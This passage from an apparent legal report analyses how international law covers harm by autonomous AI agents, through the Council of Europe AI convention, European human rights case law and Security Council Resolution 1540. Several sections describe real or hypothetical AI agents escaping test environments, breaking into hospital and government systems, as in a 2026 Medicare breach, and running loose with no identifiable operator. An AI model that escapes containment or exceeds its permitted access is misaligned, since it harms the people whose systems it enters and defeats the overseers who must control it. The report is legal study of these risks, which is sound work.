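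Governments would struggle to agree on such a fund, particularly the United States and China, whose rivalry Tran considers a major obstacle. It would still be worth having with fewer members. The country with the most frontier developers could start one under its own law and open it to foreign victims, in line with the Commission's principle of non-discrimination. Congress set a precedent for starting at home when it passed the Price-Anderson Act three years before European states signed the Paris Convention.

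## The Council of Europe convention and the duty to regulate private AI companies

Compensation helps victims after an accident, but human rights law also obliges governments to protect people beforehand, including from private companies, and lets individuals complain when a government fails to do so. Many of the leading cases come from the European Court of Human Rights, which hears complaints against the 46 member states of the Council of Europe, an organisation separate from the European Union. In 2024 the Council adopted a convention on AI that builds on these duties but leaves governments considerable freedom in how they regulate companies.

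### Protecting people from private parties

In 1988 a London schoolteacher who had become obsessed with a pupil, Ahmet Osman, shot and wounded the boy and killed his father. The family argued that the police had ignored the warning signs. In *Osman v. United Kingdom* (1998), the Court held that authorities violate the right to life if they knew, or ought to have known, of a "real and immediate risk" to an identified person's life from a third party's criminal acts, and did not take reasonable measures within their powers that might have averted it (paragraph 116). The duty must not impose an impossible or disproportionate burden. The family lost on this point because they could not identify a stage at which the police should have known that the family's lives were in danger.

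A government would have this kind of knowledge if it learned that an AI agent was shutting down equipment in a particular hospital, but not if it knew only that agents sometimes break into hospitals, because then no particular patient would be in immediate danger. The reference to criminal acts also fits poorly with an agent's unintended act.

*Öneryıldız v. Turkey* (2004) is a better model for AI. In 1993 methane exploded at a municipal rubbish tip in Istanbul and buried nearby slum houses, killing 39 people, including nine close relatives of the man who brought the case. An expert report had warned of the danger two years earlier. The Court held that the duty to protect life applies to any activity, public or private, that may endanger life, and especially to industrial activities that are dangerous by nature (paragraph 71). A state must regulate the licensing, operation, security and supervision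 of such activities, and must make the people who run them take practical precautions (paragraph 90). The Court found that Turkey had breached this duty, even though nobody had intended the explosion.

The Court went further in *Budayeva v. Russia* (2008), finding a breach because the authorities had neglected mudslide defences and given no adequate warning. The Court gives governments more latitude over natural hazards than over dangers that people create, so a government could expect stricter scrutiny over AI agents. The government could still argue that running an agent is not inherently dangerous. That defence would be strong for an agent that drafts letters but weak for one that can run commands on a water company's computers.

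Human rights law also protects personal data. In *I. v. Finland* (2008), a nurse with HIV suspected that colleagues at the public hospital where she was also a patient had read her file. The hospital had not kept adequate records of who had opened the file, so she could not prove it and lost in the Finnish courts. The Court found that Finland had violated her right to privacy. By the same reasoning, if an AI agent copied a patient's records from a badly protected public hospital, the patient might win a case against the state, even if nobody could find the agent's operator.

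That state would usually be the patient's own, whereas due diligence concerns the state where the harm originates. The European Convention on Human Rights protects people within a state's jurisdiction, which is mainly territorial. In *Duarte Agostinho* (2024), six young people in Portugal complained about the greenhouse gas emissions of Portugal and 32 other states. The Court refused to hold that the other states had jurisdiction over the complainants merely because those states' emissions affected them. A patient in Lisbon injured by a German company's agent could therefore complain about Portugal's precautions, but probably not about Germany's regulation of the company. In a 2017 advisory opinion, the Inter-American Court of Human Rights took the broader view that people abroad can come within a state's jurisdiction if it has effective control over the activity that harmed them. That approach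 would help victims of AI agents much more, but the European Court has declined to follow it.

### What the AI convention covers

The Council of Europe (2024) opened its Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence and Human Rights, Democracy and the Rule of Law for signature in Vilnius on 5 September 2024. The convention's explanatory report (Council of Europe, 2024) is a useful guide to what the drafters meant but not an authoritative interpretation.

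Article 2 defines an AI system as a machine-based system that infers from its input, "for explicit or implicit objectives", how to generate outputs that may influence physical or virtual environments. The definition comes from the OECD, which revised it in November 2023. AI agents easily meet it. Because it includes influence on virtual environments, the convention is not limited to physical consequences, as the International Law Commission's articles on prevention are.

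The obligations apply to "activities within the lifecycle" of AI systems, from design to retirement, whoever carries them out (paragraph 15 of the explanatory report). These activities must have the potential to interfere with human rights, democracy or the rule of law. An agent that copied health records or disabled a polling system would be well within this scope. An agent that damaged a factory's stock list might not be, since the convention does not expressly regulate the economic side of AI. The convention is meant to make states apply their existing obligations to AI, and it creates no new human rights (paragraph 13).

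### The choice over private companies

Under Article 3(1)(a), each party must apply the convention to public authorities and to private actors working on their behalf. If a health ministry hires a company to run an AI agent that allocates hospital beds, all the convention's duties apply.

Other private companies fall under Article 3(1)(b), which requires each party to "address risks and impacts" from their activities in a way that conforms with the convention's object and purpose. Each party must declare whether it will do this by applying the principles and obligations in Chapters II to VI to these companies or by taking "other appropriate measures". Most frontier laboratories are private companies, so this choice largely determines how far the convention applies to the agents this report covers.

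The choice came out of negotiations that ran from June 2022 to March 2024, according to EU Monitor, a site that follows EU legislation. Eleven non-member states took part, including the United States, Japan, Israel and Australia. Press reports at the time said the United States wanted a treaty for public bodies that states could choose to extend to companies, while the European Commission opposed a general exemption for the private sector. Some of the text was still unsettled in December 2023, when a Council of Europe draft had competing options for the preamble's wording on privacy. Stoyanova's *Council of Europe Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence* also traces the treatment of public and private actors to the setting in which states negotiated the treaty.

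The second option gives governments wide discretion. According to paragraph 29 of the explanatory report, a party must address the risks but may use administrative or voluntary measures instead of new legislation. A government could perhaps meet this obligation through existing privacy law and an agreement under which laboratories test their own agents. The drafters expected governments that choose this option to develop their approach over time (paragraph 30), but a party may amend its declaration at any time, and no provision expressly stops it from moving to weaker measures.

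A party cannot use Article 3(1)(b) to reduce its existing human rights obligations, so a European government that chose the looser option would still have to regulate dangerous activities under *Öneryıldız*. Within two years of joining, and periodically after that, each party must also report what it has done (Article 24). A government that had declared it would rely on voluntary commitments would have to describe the results to the other parties.

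### Risk management, accountability and remedies

Article 16 comes closest to a duty to prevent harm. Each party must adopt or maintain measures to identify, assess, prevent and mitigate the risks of AI systems. These measures must take account of how severe and probable the effects are, continue throughout the system's lifecycle, and include monitoring and documentation. Where appropriate, they must require testing before first use and after significant changes. This may include giving independent auditors access to parts of the system (paragraph 109). Each party must also assess whether to ban or suspend uses incompatible with human rights, but it decides which uses those are.

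Article 16 covers unintended harms, such as an agent breaking into a stranger's computer. A developer might object that it refers to a system's "context and intended use", but the article also requires states to consider potential impacts and to monitor for adverse ones. Both requirements would be pointless if only intended effects counted.

Under Article 9, each party must ensure accountability and responsibility for adverse impacts. The drafters wanted actions and decisions to be traceable to specific individuals or entities (paragraph 68). A state could meet this requirement by making developers keep logs and data centres verify their large customers, which would make it less likely that an agent has no identifiable operator.

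Article 14 requires accessible and effective remedies for human rights violations, but only "to the extent remedies are required by" a party's other international obligations. Parties must ensure that operators document systems that could significantly affect human rights, and that people can complain to an authority. Much of the article seems to have been written for people refused a loan or a benefit by an algorithm, because it concerns information for contesting a decision. A hospital patient hurt by an AI agent from abroad would mainly want to know whose agent it was and who would pay.

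Article 15 requires effective safeguards where an AI system significantly affects human rights. Paragraph 103 of the explanatory report gives human oversight as an example, and adds that, where appropriate, a system should have built-in constraints that it cannot override and should respond to its human operator. This describes what failed in several of the 2026 incidents better than any of the convention's articles do. But the report is not authoritative, its guidance here concerns systems that make or inform decisions affecting human rights, and a party could satisfy Article 15 in other ways.

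Supervision is mostly national. Each party must have at least one independent body with adequate powers and expertise to oversee compliance (Article 26). This body may be part of a government department that also assesses AI systems (paragraph 142), which could weaken its independence. Internationally, a Conference of the Parties discusses problems and makes non-binding recommendations. Parties settle disputes by negotiation or other peaceful means that they agree on (Article 29), so one party cannot take another to court under the convention. The convention gives individuals no international complaint procedure, though residents of Council of Europe states can still apply to the European Court of Human Rights under the European Convention on Human Rights.

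### National security and defence

Article 3(2) allows a party not to apply the convention to activities "related to the protection of its national security interests". The exclusion does not depend on who carries out the activity (paragraph 32), so it could cover a private contractor whose agent searches foreign networks for an intelligence service. The activity must still comply with international law, including human rights law. If the same model is also sold to banks, the convention still covers their use of it.

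Article 3(4) excludes matters of national defence altogether. The drafters took this wording from the Council of Europe's founding statute, which keeps defence outside the organisation's work, and noted that other international law still applies (paragraph 36). If an army's AI agent got out of a military network and disabled a civilian clinic, the clinic's government would have to rely on the law of state responsibility. It would probably be better off doing so anyway, because that law treats the army's conduct as the state's own.

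The national security exclusion is the more worrying of the two because "related to" is broad and each government will be the first to judge what its own interests are. Governments increasingly describe frontier AI as a matter of national security. A government could not convincingly exclude a laboratory's whole training programme on that ground, but if it had asked the laboratory to test an agent's ability to attack networks, it might exclude those tests, which are among the most likely to go wrong.

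### Would the convention cover an agent that escapes a test?

Article 3(3) excludes research and development on AI systems "not yet made available for use" from the convention, unless the developer conducts testing or "similar activities" in a way that could affect human rights, democracy or the rule of law. The exclusion matters for the Medicare breach because OpenAI had not released the model.

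The exception depends on the potential for harm, not on actual harm or anyone's intention. A developer that lets an agent run commands on the live internet creates this potential before the agent does anything wrong, so the convention would apply from the start of the test. The Medicare test probably qualifies, because an agent that could take credentials from a government health system could plausibly have reached private information. OpenAI's agent was being trained as well as tested, but training an agent by setting it tasks on other people's systems seems close enough to testing to count as a "similar activity".

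It is harder to say whether the exception covers an agent that escapes from a sealed environment. Suppose a laboratory disconnects an agent from the internet, and the agent escapes through a previously unknown fault in the equipment. The victim's government could argue that the escape proves the potential was there. The laboratory's government could answer that the words "in such a way" refer to how the developer ran the test, and that this developer ran it safely. The second reading seems somewhat better for a first, unexpected escape. Under the first reading, every research project would fall outside the exclusion as soon as something went wrong, and nobody could know in advance which rules applied. But the second reading would give little protection to a laboratory that repeated the test after an escape or ignored published reports of similar escapes.

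Even if the exclusion did not apply, the convention would cover a private company's activities through Article 3(1)(b). A government that had chosen "other appropriate measures" would then only have to show that it had addressed the risk in some suitable way. The exception has more effect on a public laboratory, or in a country that applies the full obligations to companies.

Two provisions apply even to excluded research. Article 13 calls on parties to enable, as appropriate, controlled environments for testing AI under official supervision. Article 25(2) requires parties to exchange, as appropriate, useful information about significant effects on human rights, including risks that arise in research and in the private sector. If the United States and Australia had both been parties in August 2026, and American officials had known of the Medicare intrusion, Australia could have cited Article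 25(2) as a reason for them to share that information promptly. The United States could have argued that sharing it was not "appropriate", and Article 25(2) does not oblige companies to report anything to their governments.

### Unintended acts, untraceable agents and victims abroad

None of the convention's main duties depends on a human decision to cause harm. The state must act on risks from AI systems, and a system can have objectives that nobody made explicit. Even the provisions on contesting decisions cover decisions that the system itself takes. The convention does presuppose an activity by a public or private body, such as designing, testing or running the system, but that activity is easy to identify when a system does something nobody intended.

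The convention is harder to apply to an agent with no identifiable operator. A state could have regulated building the model and starting the agent, but after the agent escapes, nobody may be carrying out any activity to regulate. The reference to retirement helps a little, because it makes shutting a system down part of its lifecycle. A state could therefore require operators to switch off agents that have finished their work, and an abandoned agent would be evidence that the state had not done so. The convention offers much less once the agent has escaped.

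| Duty | Unintended act | Agent with no identifiable operator |
|---|---|---|
| Manage risks (Article 16) | Applies before and after release | Useful mainly before the agent is loose |
| Ensure accountability (Article 9) | The state can make the operator answer | The state should have made tracing possible |
| Provide remedies (Article 14) | The victim can complain and perhaps claim | The victim can complain, but may find nobody to pay |
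| Exchange information (Article 25) | Applies | Applies, and may help to find the operator |

It is uncertain whether the convention protects victims abroad. Unlike the European human rights treaty, the AI convention has no clause limiting it to people within a party's jurisdiction. Article 32 lets a party specify the territory to which the convention applies, but this seems to concern where the regulated activity takes place. On that reading, a duty to reduce the risks of an agent that a company runs in Paris would protect a patient in Toronto as well as one in Lyon. Article 17 also forbids discrimination "on any ground" in implementing the convention, which would make it awkward for a state to ignore risks merely because they endanger foreigners.

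But Articles 4 and 14 refer back to each party's existing human rights obligations, which usually apply only within its jurisdiction. The United States, for example, has long maintained that the UN treaty on civil and political rights does not apply to its conduct outside its territory. The preventive duties therefore seem to protect people abroad, but the right to a remedy may not extend to them. If both states were parties, a foreign government could raise a failure to prevent harm with the state of origin, but it could not obtain a ruling without that state's agreement.

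### Signatures, ratifications and declarations

The EU and more than a dozen states have signed the convention. They include the United States, Israel, Japan and Canada, according to Newsbeast's *Το Ευρωκοινοβούλιο υπερψήφισε την πρώτη διεθνή, νομικά δεσμευτική συνθήκη*. Ukraine signed on 15 May 2025, according to eucrim's *CoE Ratifications*. North Macedonia has also signed, and planned a legal analysis before ratifying, according to Meta.mk's *Македонија ја потпиша Рамковната конвенција на Советот на Европа за вештачка интелигенција*. Australia helped to negotiate the text and may sign it, but apparently has not. China did not take part in the negotiations, and could join only after the convention enters into force and if all the parties consent.

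Signing does not make a state a party. The convention enters into force on the first day of the month after three months have passed since the fifth ratification, and at least three of the five ratifying states must be Council of Europe members. It does not appear to have met this requirement. If the fifth ratification came in October 2026, the convention would take effect on 1 February 2027. Until then, a signatory should not defeat the treaty's purpose, but the convention does not require it to regulate anyone. The convention would therefore not have bound the United States during the Medicare incident, regardless of what Article 3 means.

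The EU is probably the most important candidate. According to SUD.UA's *Європа вводить обов’язкові правила для державних органів щодо штучного інтелекту*, the European Parliament approved joining the convention by 455 votes to 101, with 74 abstentions, but the Council of the EU, where member governments sit, still had to give final approval. The proposal, reproduced in EU Monitor's *Legal provisions of COM(2025)265* (2025), would also approve the declarations that the EU must submit. Since the AI Act already binds private companies, the EU could accept the full obligations for them without much new legislation. Other governments have more to decide. Switzerland, for example, signed in March 2025 but planned to have a draft law ready for consultation only by the end of 2026.

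The United States seems unlikely to ratify the convention for now. The Biden administration signed it, but the Trump administration has since moved against both federal and state rules on AI. If the United States did ratify, it could choose "other appropriate measures" and cite its voluntary agreements with the AI laboratories.

### Whether the compromise was worth it

Critics of the private-sector compromise include the Council of Europe's own Parliamentary Assembly. *Council of Europe Finalizes Draft AI Treaty, but Concerns Remain*, by the Center for AI and Digital Policy (CAIDP), an American advocacy group, reports that the Assembly welcomed the treaty but regretted that it "does not cover to an equal extent public and private actors", which could leave a significant loophole. CAIDP's founder sat on the committees that drafted the treaty (author's note to Rotenberg (2025), *Framework Convention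 on Artificial Intelligence and Human Rights*), so the criticism does not come only from outsiders.

The criticism seems right for harm by autonomous agents. The convention's firmest rules apply to public bodies such as benefits offices. These bodies create risks too, but a frontier AI laboratory is far more likely to produce an agent that breaks into a foreign hospital.

Defenders can reply that the realistic alternatives were a treaty without the United States or one that let states leave companies out entirely. The adopted text requires every party to address risks from private actors, declare how it will do so and report on it. North Macedonia's justice minister, Igor Filkov, welcomed the flexibility it gives states to fit the measures to their own legal systems. This matters for small countries, which have few AI developers and even fewer officials who could supervise them.

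This was a reasonable argument in 2024, but it depended on the United States joining. If the United States never ratifies, the Europeans will have accepted a weaker text for little gain. Their loss is limited because the AI Act and the case law of the European Court of Human Rights bind them anyway. The main losers would be people in countries that join later and copy the weakest acceptable declaration.

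Druzin and colleagues instead criticize the convention for not specifically addressing the risk of human extinction. They are right, but Article 16 covers risks to human rights in general and calls on states to weigh severity as well as probability. A government could use it against catastrophic risks from AI, but an unwilling government could hardly be forced to.

The declarations may be useful in disputes about due diligence. A government that has declared how it will control private developers has publicly stated what it considers appropriate, and an injured state could ask whether it did even that. The declarations would also show what other governments regard as normal, which Australia would have struggled to prove over the Medicare portal.

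States could also add a protocol to the convention that requires companies to report escapes and governments to pass the warnings on. The preamble refers to further instruments on specific issues, and the drafters expected major changes to take the form of protocols (paragraph 149), because an ordinary amendment needs every party's acceptance. A protocol could bind only the states that chose to join it, so the governments most worried about AI agents would not have to wait for the rest.

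## What Resolution 1540 requires of states

Treaties on weapons of mass destruction bind only the states that join them, as a protocol to the AI convention would. In 2004 the Security Council addressed this weakness by adopting Resolution 1540, which applies to every state. The resolution is also much more specific than due diligence, because it lists laws and controls that states must have whether or not anything has gone wrong.

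### Why the Council acted in April 2004

Three treaties already dealt with these weapons: the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (1968), the Biological Weapons Convention (1972) and the Chemical Weapons Convention (1993). *The Implementation of UN Security Council Resolution 1540*, a case study from the Stimson Center, a Washington research institute, describes them as a patchwork with different memberships and provisions. India, Israel and Pakistan had never joined the nuclear treaty. The treaties also applied mainly to governments. The biological and chemical conventions required their parties to extend the bans to private people, but many parties had not passed the necessary laws, and the nuclear treaty had no equivalent clause.

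After the attacks of 11 September 2001, governments feared that terrorists would acquire nuclear, chemical or biological weapons. The Japanese sect Aum Shinrikyo had already made sarin, a nerve agent, and released it on the Tokyo subway in 1995, killing more than a dozen people. Japan had no law specifically against making sarin until after that attack.

Then, in February 2004, A. Q. Khan, who had led Pakistan's uranium enrichment programme, confessed on television to running a network that sold nuclear technology abroad. His customers were governments, including Libya's, so this was a different danger, in which manufacturers, shippers and brokers sold for profit what the treaties were supposed to control. One supplier was a factory in Malaysia, which did not pass a general law on such exports until 2010.

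The United States started the Proliferation Security Initiative in 2003 to intercept suspicious shipments, but it was voluntary and open only to invited states. The Security Council could impose binding rules under Chapter VII of the UN Charter. Chatham House, the London policy institute, explained in 2004 that the Council could do this by repeating its 1992 finding that the spread of weapons of mass destruction threatened international peace. The Council adopted Resolution 1540 unanimously on 28 April 2004, although some states, such as India, complained that it was legislating for the whole world.

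### Support, prohibition and control

Paragraph 1 of the UN Security Council's *Resolution 1540 (2004)* forbids states to give "any form of support" to non-State actors that try to develop, acquire, manufacture, possess, transport, transfer or use nuclear, chemical or biological weapons, or their means of delivery. Support could be money, training, a safe place to work or weapon drawings. The paragraph makes no exception for small contributions, or for rebels whose cause a government favours. The resolution defines means of delivery as missiles, rockets and other unmanned systems specially designed to deliver these weapons, so it covers a chemical weapon carried in an ordinary van but not the van.

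Paragraph 2 requires every state to adopt and enforce laws that prohibit any non-State actor from doing the same seven things, and from attempting them, taking part as an accomplice, or assisting or financing them. A law that banned only the use of a chemical weapon would not be enough, since the police could not act until after the attack. The paragraph mentions terrorism in particular but does not limit the ban to it, so the law must also cover a dealer who would sell a weapon to anyone for profit. Each state follows its own national procedures, so one may amend its criminal code while another passes a separate statute for each kind of weapon.

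Paragraph 3 requires domestic controls over the weapons and related materials. Related materials are materials, equipment and technology that could help someone make or use the weapons and that are covered by relevant treaties and arrangements or included on national control lists. Subparagraph (a) requires states to account for these items and secure them in production, use, storage and transport. For example, a laboratory that keeps anthrax should know how much it has, where each sample is and who has handled it. Subparagraph (b) requires physical protection, such as guards, locks and alarms. Subparagraph (c) requires border officials and police to work to detect, deter, prevent and combat illegal trafficking and brokering, with other countries' help where necessary. These efforts must comply with international law, so the paragraph does not give states a right to stop foreign ships on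 the high seas.

Export controls, under (d), get the most detail. They must cover goods that leave the country, pass through it, or are moved from one ship to another on the way elsewhere (trans-shipment). Khan's network had sent centrifuge parts to Libya through Dubai. A state must also control the financing and transport of such trade, check who will finally use the goods, and set criminal or civil penalties. Each government chooses which goods to control and which licences to require, and the WTO observes that the resolution prescribes no specific trade measures.

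Paragraphs 1 to 3 are binding decisions. Elsewhere the Council mostly "calls upon" states to act, for example by sending a first report within six months or drawing up control lists when necessary. In its 1971 opinion on Namibia, the International Court of Justice treated a paragraph with this softer wording as binding because of its context. In Resolution 1540, though, paragraph 4 uses "decides" for setting up a committee and "calls upon" for the reports in the same sentence, so the difference in wording looks deliberate. A state that has never reported has therefore probably not broken the resolution, but a state without the required laws has. The soft wording on control lists causes a practical problem, because a customs officer without a list cannot easily tell that a particular pump or valve needs a licence.

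### "Appropriate" and "effective"

The laws under paragraph 2 and most of the controls under paragraph 3 must be "appropriate" and "effective". The resolution defines neither word, so they have their ordinary meaning. An appropriate measure suits the state's circumstances. For example, a country with nuclear reactors needs people who can account for the fuel, while an island with a busy port and no nuclear industry needs customs officers who can recognise suspicious cargo.

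An effective measure must be able to work in practice, which limits the discretion that "appropriate" gives states. A law with a trivial fine, or one that no official knows how to apply, may be all that a poor government can manage, but it is not effective. On this point the resolution is stricter than due diligence, which requires less of a state with limited means. Paragraph 7 recognises that some states may need help and invites others to offer it, but exempts no state in the meantime.

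Each state judges its own measures first. The *Report of Kazakhstan on the implementation of Security Council resolution 1540 (2004)* (2019), for example, describes Kazakhstan's measures as "appropriate and effective", and no outside body is responsible for confirming or rejecting such descriptions. The Stimson Center notes that countries disagree about what is appropriate, but finds that exchanging model laws and good practices has brought their views closer together. States can probably agree more easily on the wording of a good law than on whether a particular police force enforces it well.

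### Which duties are about results

The table sorts the resolution's paragraphs into obligations of conduct and obligations of result, following the most natural reading of the text. The resolution does not use these terms, and no court has sorted its paragraphs into them.

| Duty | Kind | What would show a breach |
|---|---|---|
| Give no support (paragraph 1) | Result | A single delivery of money, equipment or advice |
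| Have the laws (paragraph 2) | Result | No law, or one that leaves out financing |
| Enforce the laws (paragraph 2) | Conduct | Police ignore credible evidence |
| Set up the controls (paragraph 3) | Result | No rules on inventories, or no export licensing |
| Use the controls to prevent proliferation (paragraph 3) | Conduct | Inspectors never visit, or nobody acts on their reports |

Suppose a technician at a private laboratory steals a dangerous bacterium and sells it to a stranger. If the country had never made such sales illegal, it was in breach of the resolution years before the theft. If it had outlawed them, required the laboratory to keep an inventory, inspected the laboratory and promptly arrested the technician, it has done its duty, even if the police never recover the sample. If inspectors had reported missing samples for three years and their ministry had ignored the reports,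 the country has failed to make a proper effort.

It seems better to treat the theft as evidence that the controls may have been inadequate, which the state would then have to answer, than as automatic proof of a breach. One could argue that "effective" turns every duty into one of result, since controls that let the bacterium out were not effective. But that reading would make the softer word "appropriate" almost pointless, and it would put even the most careful government in breach after one clever theft.

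Under the duties of result, a state that lacks a required law is in breach from the start, and other governments can object without proving damage, knowledge or causation, which they mostly cannot do under due diligence. A duty that other states can invoke before an accident would be a considerable improvement for autonomous AI, where the first serious accident might be very severe.

### The Committee and its experts

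Resolution 1540 has no inspectors and no penalty for a state that does not comply. Paragraph 4 set up a committee of all fifteen Council members, now known as the 1540 Committee, to report to the Council on how states implement the resolution. Since 2011 the Committee has had a formal Group of Experts, which advises it, helps governments with their plans and speaks at workshops. According to *Non-Proliferation* (2026), by the independent organisation Security Council Report, the experts' proposals go ahead only if no Committee member objects, so any of the fifteen members can block one, not just the five permanent ones.

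The Council has expressly kept the experts on to support the Committee, so the Stimson Center's statement that they have no mandate is too strong. But they may not approach a government unprompted or advise it on how best to implement the resolution. As a result, a country with several gaps in its law gets no official guidance on which is the most dangerous.

Members disagree about how much freedom the experts should have. The United Nations' *Security Council Reaffirms Importance of 1540 Committee*, a summary of a meeting in August 2025, records Russia's view that control and oversight are not the Committee's functions, and that the resolution must not become a pretext for interfering in states' internal affairs. The United States accused Russia of keeping experts away from events on subjects such as synthetic pathogens and chemical weapons investigations. Russia's worry about interference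 is fair for inspections, and many smaller states might share it, but it is harder to see how an expert speaking at a conference would infringe a state's sovereignty.

Russia also objected to bringing digital development and information security into the Committee's work, so a government that wanted the Committee to consider AI agents should expect resistance.

The Committee tracks each country's laws in a matrix, which is a large checklist. For each kind of weapon and each activity in the resolution, the matrix records whether the country has a relevant law and a penalty. The Committee has used it since 2005 and fills it in from national reports, official government information and information from international organisations. Slides from a *Consultation Meeting on the Republic of Montenegros Voluntary* action plan describe the matrix as a reference tool, not a measure of compliance. An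 empty box may mean that the country has no law, or only that the Committee has not found one. The template dates from 2017, and South Korea has asked the Committee to consider whether it still suits the technology.

States also name points of contact, officials in their capital or at the UN who are responsible for the resolution. They may also write voluntary action plans. A government that needs a draft law or training for its customs officers can ask the Committee, which passes the request to states and organisations that have offered help. In November 2024 the Committee changed this procedure to make it faster.

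### The extension to 2032

The Council first gave the Committee two years. It renewed the mandate several times, once for ten years, and then twice for short periods in 2021 and 2022 while the Committee finished a comprehensive review. On 30 November 2022, the day the last short extension ran out, the Council unanimously adopted *Resolution 2663 (2022)*, which extends the Committee's mandate to 30 November 2032. The obligations in paragraphs 1 to 3 of Resolution 1540 have no expiry date, so they would still bind states if the Council let the Committee lapse.

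The negotiations were difficult, according to Security Council Report's *Non-Proliferation* (2022), and Mexico, which chaired the Committee, had circulated its first draft only on 14 November. The United Nations' *Security Council Extends Mandate of Committee Monitoring Nuclear, Biological, Chemical Weapons* (2022) reports that Britain regretted how little the text did about the financing of proliferation, and that the United States regretted that it left out new tools for the experts. Both blamed one Council member without naming it. The resolution does require comprehensive reviews, the first before December 2027 and another before the mandate is up for renewal.

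Resolution 2663 also encouraged the Committee to write voluntary technical reference guides. The Council had asked it in 2011 to consider such a guide. The 1540 Committee's *What's New?* page announced the first one, on export controls under paragraph 3(d), on 8 September 2025. States can now compare their own rules with an official account of what "appropriate effective" export controls look like, but they need not follow it. There is no such guide yet for the laws required by paragraph 2 or the other controls in paragraph 3.

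### The record, and what it leaves out

On 16 March 2026, the Council held its annual briefing on the Committee. The United States, that month's Council president, gave the briefing because members had not yet agreed on a chair for the Committee. According to *1540er* (2026), a newsletter from the UN's disarmament office (UNODA), all the Council members affirmed the resolution's importance, and many wanted the Committee to have a chair and a full group of experts. Three of the nine expert posts were vacant. In Britain's statement at the meeting, *Resolution 1540 remains as important to international security today*, Jennifer MacNaughtan complained that "unwarranted objections" were still keeping the experts from outreach events.

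The Committee had at least agreed on a programme of work for 2026, after failing to adopt one in 2025 despite six revisions of the draft. The United States blamed China for spreading false claims that export controls harm ordinary trade, which China denied. Laura Navalta, a British adviser who worked on the 2026 programme, told the UNODA newsletter that it passed after a single draft, partly because the draft avoided subjects members might disagree on. Avoiding them was sensible, but it probably leaves the most contested gaps for later.

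Implementation looks strong on paper. According to the 1540 Committee's *Briefing to the Security Council by the Chair* (2025), 185 UN members had submitted a report and eight had not. By March 2026, 157 had named a point of contact. Thirty-nine states had written a total of 48 action plans, and 46 states and 20 international organisations had offered assistance.

These figures measure paperwork, not how well states carry out the resolution. Under paragraph 4, a first report may describe steps that a state has taken or those it "intend[s] to take", so a state could be counted among the 185 after describing only its plans. Reports also go out of date. Liberia's latest, for example, is from 2013. Having a point of contact does not guarantee that anyone is doing the work. The Stimson Center describes a 2020 survey that reached 105 of the 123 states with points of contact at the time. Only 34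 replied, and many of the officials had trouble with reporting and were unclear about their role.

Assistance has a similar weakness because states must request it. In August 2025 the Committee's chair reported 33 requests from 24 states, and about twice as many states offering help. Some governments may not need help, but others may lack the staff to write a request, and governments with no interest in controls will not ask.

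Nearly 22 years after the Council required every state to control exports, only six of the eleven members of ASEAN, the association of Southeast Asian states, have national export control legislation, according to UNODA. The other five may have customs or criminal laws that cover part of the subject, and the six may not enforce the laws they have. At a forum in Manila in March 2026, officials from Japan and the Philippines stressed that judging an export control system now requires looking beyond its licensing procedures and control lists to how early it identifies risks and how thoroughly companies and other institutions apply the rules.

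Nobody can count the weapons that the resolution has kept out of private hands, and the known failures are hard to interpret. Investigators from the UN and the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons found that Islamic State had used sulphur mustard in Syria in 2015. The Syrian government had lost control of the territory where this happened, so better legislation would have done little to prevent it. The absence of a nuclear attack by terrorists is also weak evidence that the resolution works, because making a nuclear weapon is very hard even where nobody enforces the law.

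The Committee is now preparing the comprehensive review due in 2027, and asked states to send updated information for their matrices by the end of May 2026. If the review relies mainly on the matrices, it will again be a count of laws. Figures for prosecutions, seizures, refused licences and inspections would be better evidence of whether states enforce those laws, but governments would have to volunteer most of these figures, and those with the weakest enforcement have the least reason to.

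## Whether an AI agent can be a non-State actor under Resolution 1540

Resolution 1540 requires every government to have laws that stop non-State actors from making or acquiring nuclear, chemical or biological weapons. An AI agent that tried to acquire one on its own initiative would break those laws only if it counted as a non-State actor. In a footnote to the resolution, the UN Security Council defined the term as an "individual or entity" that is "not acting under the lawful authority of any State" when conducting activities the resolution covers. No court appears to have ruled on whether software can meet that definition.

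The International Court of Justice explained how to interpret Security Council resolutions in its 2010 opinion on Kosovo's declaration of independence. The rules for interpreting treaties offer guidance, so an interpreter starts with the ordinary meaning of the words, in their context and in light of the text's purpose. The interpreter may also need to consider what Council members said when they adopted the resolution, other resolutions on the same issue, and how UN bodies and the affected states have behaved since.

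### "Individual" and "entity"

The Council uses "individual" to mean a human being. According to the United Nations' *Security Council Authorizes 12-Month Extension of Monitoring Team Supporting Taliban Sanctions Committee* (2026), the sanctions on the Taliban's associates apply to "individuals, groups, undertakings and entities", and the last three terms cover organisations. An AI agent would therefore have to be an entity to count as a non-State actor.

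The argument against counting an AI agent as a non-State actor starts from legal personality, the capacity to hold rights and duties. *How Should the Law Treat Future AI Systems?* (Alexander, Simon and Pinard, 2025) finds that current law everywhere classes AI systems as objects, like cars and dogs, and traces the harm they do to an owner, maker or user. Paragraph 2 of the resolution requires laws that "prohibit" non-State actors from certain acts, and a prohibition imposes a duty. If an object cannot have duties, the Council can hardly have meant the word "entity" in its definition of a non-State actor to include objects.

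A thing does not become a person because a court seems to treat it as a party. In *United States v. 422 Casks of Wine*, decided by the US Supreme Court in 1828, naming the casks allowed a court to settle who was entitled to them even if the owner was absent or unknown. A river with legal personality is not a real exception. Alexander and colleagues explain that the legal person is an organisation of people with rights and duties concerning the river.

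Still, legal personality cannot be the test for whether something is an entity. The resolution's preamble gives examples of non-State actors, including those on the UN list that then covered Al-Qaida and the Taliban. Al-Qaida has no legal personality anywhere, yet it is obviously an entity. It consists of people who can obey a prohibition or go to prison for ignoring it. A better version of the narrow reading defines an entity as a body through which people act, whether or not the law recognises it. Under that definition, an AI agent with nobody behind it is not an entity.

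Supporters of a wider reading can point out that "entity" ordinarily means anything with a separate existence, and that writers on AI already use the word this way. Krook (2026), in *The AI Criminal Mastermind*, calls an AI agent "an artificial entity" while denying that it can have criminal intent. *How to Count AIs*, an article on liability for AI agents, refers to "millions of AI entities". Neither discusses Resolution 1540, but both show that the word can naturally cover software. The preamble also introduces its examples of non-State actors with "such as", so they are not exhaustive.

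The resolution's purpose also favours a wide reading. Ahlström, writing for SIPRI, explains that the Council wanted to fill gaps in the non-proliferation regime quickly. van Ham and Bosch (2007), in *Global Non-Proliferation and Counter-Terrorism*, describe the need to keep these weapons out of the "wrong hands". According to Datan (2005), in *Security Council Resolution 1540*, the text does not rely on any definition of "terrorist", so its scope does not depend on the actor's motives. A nerve agent is as dangerous under the control of a malfunctioning AI agent as in the possession of a sect, and this purpose extends to gaps that the drafters could not have foreseen.

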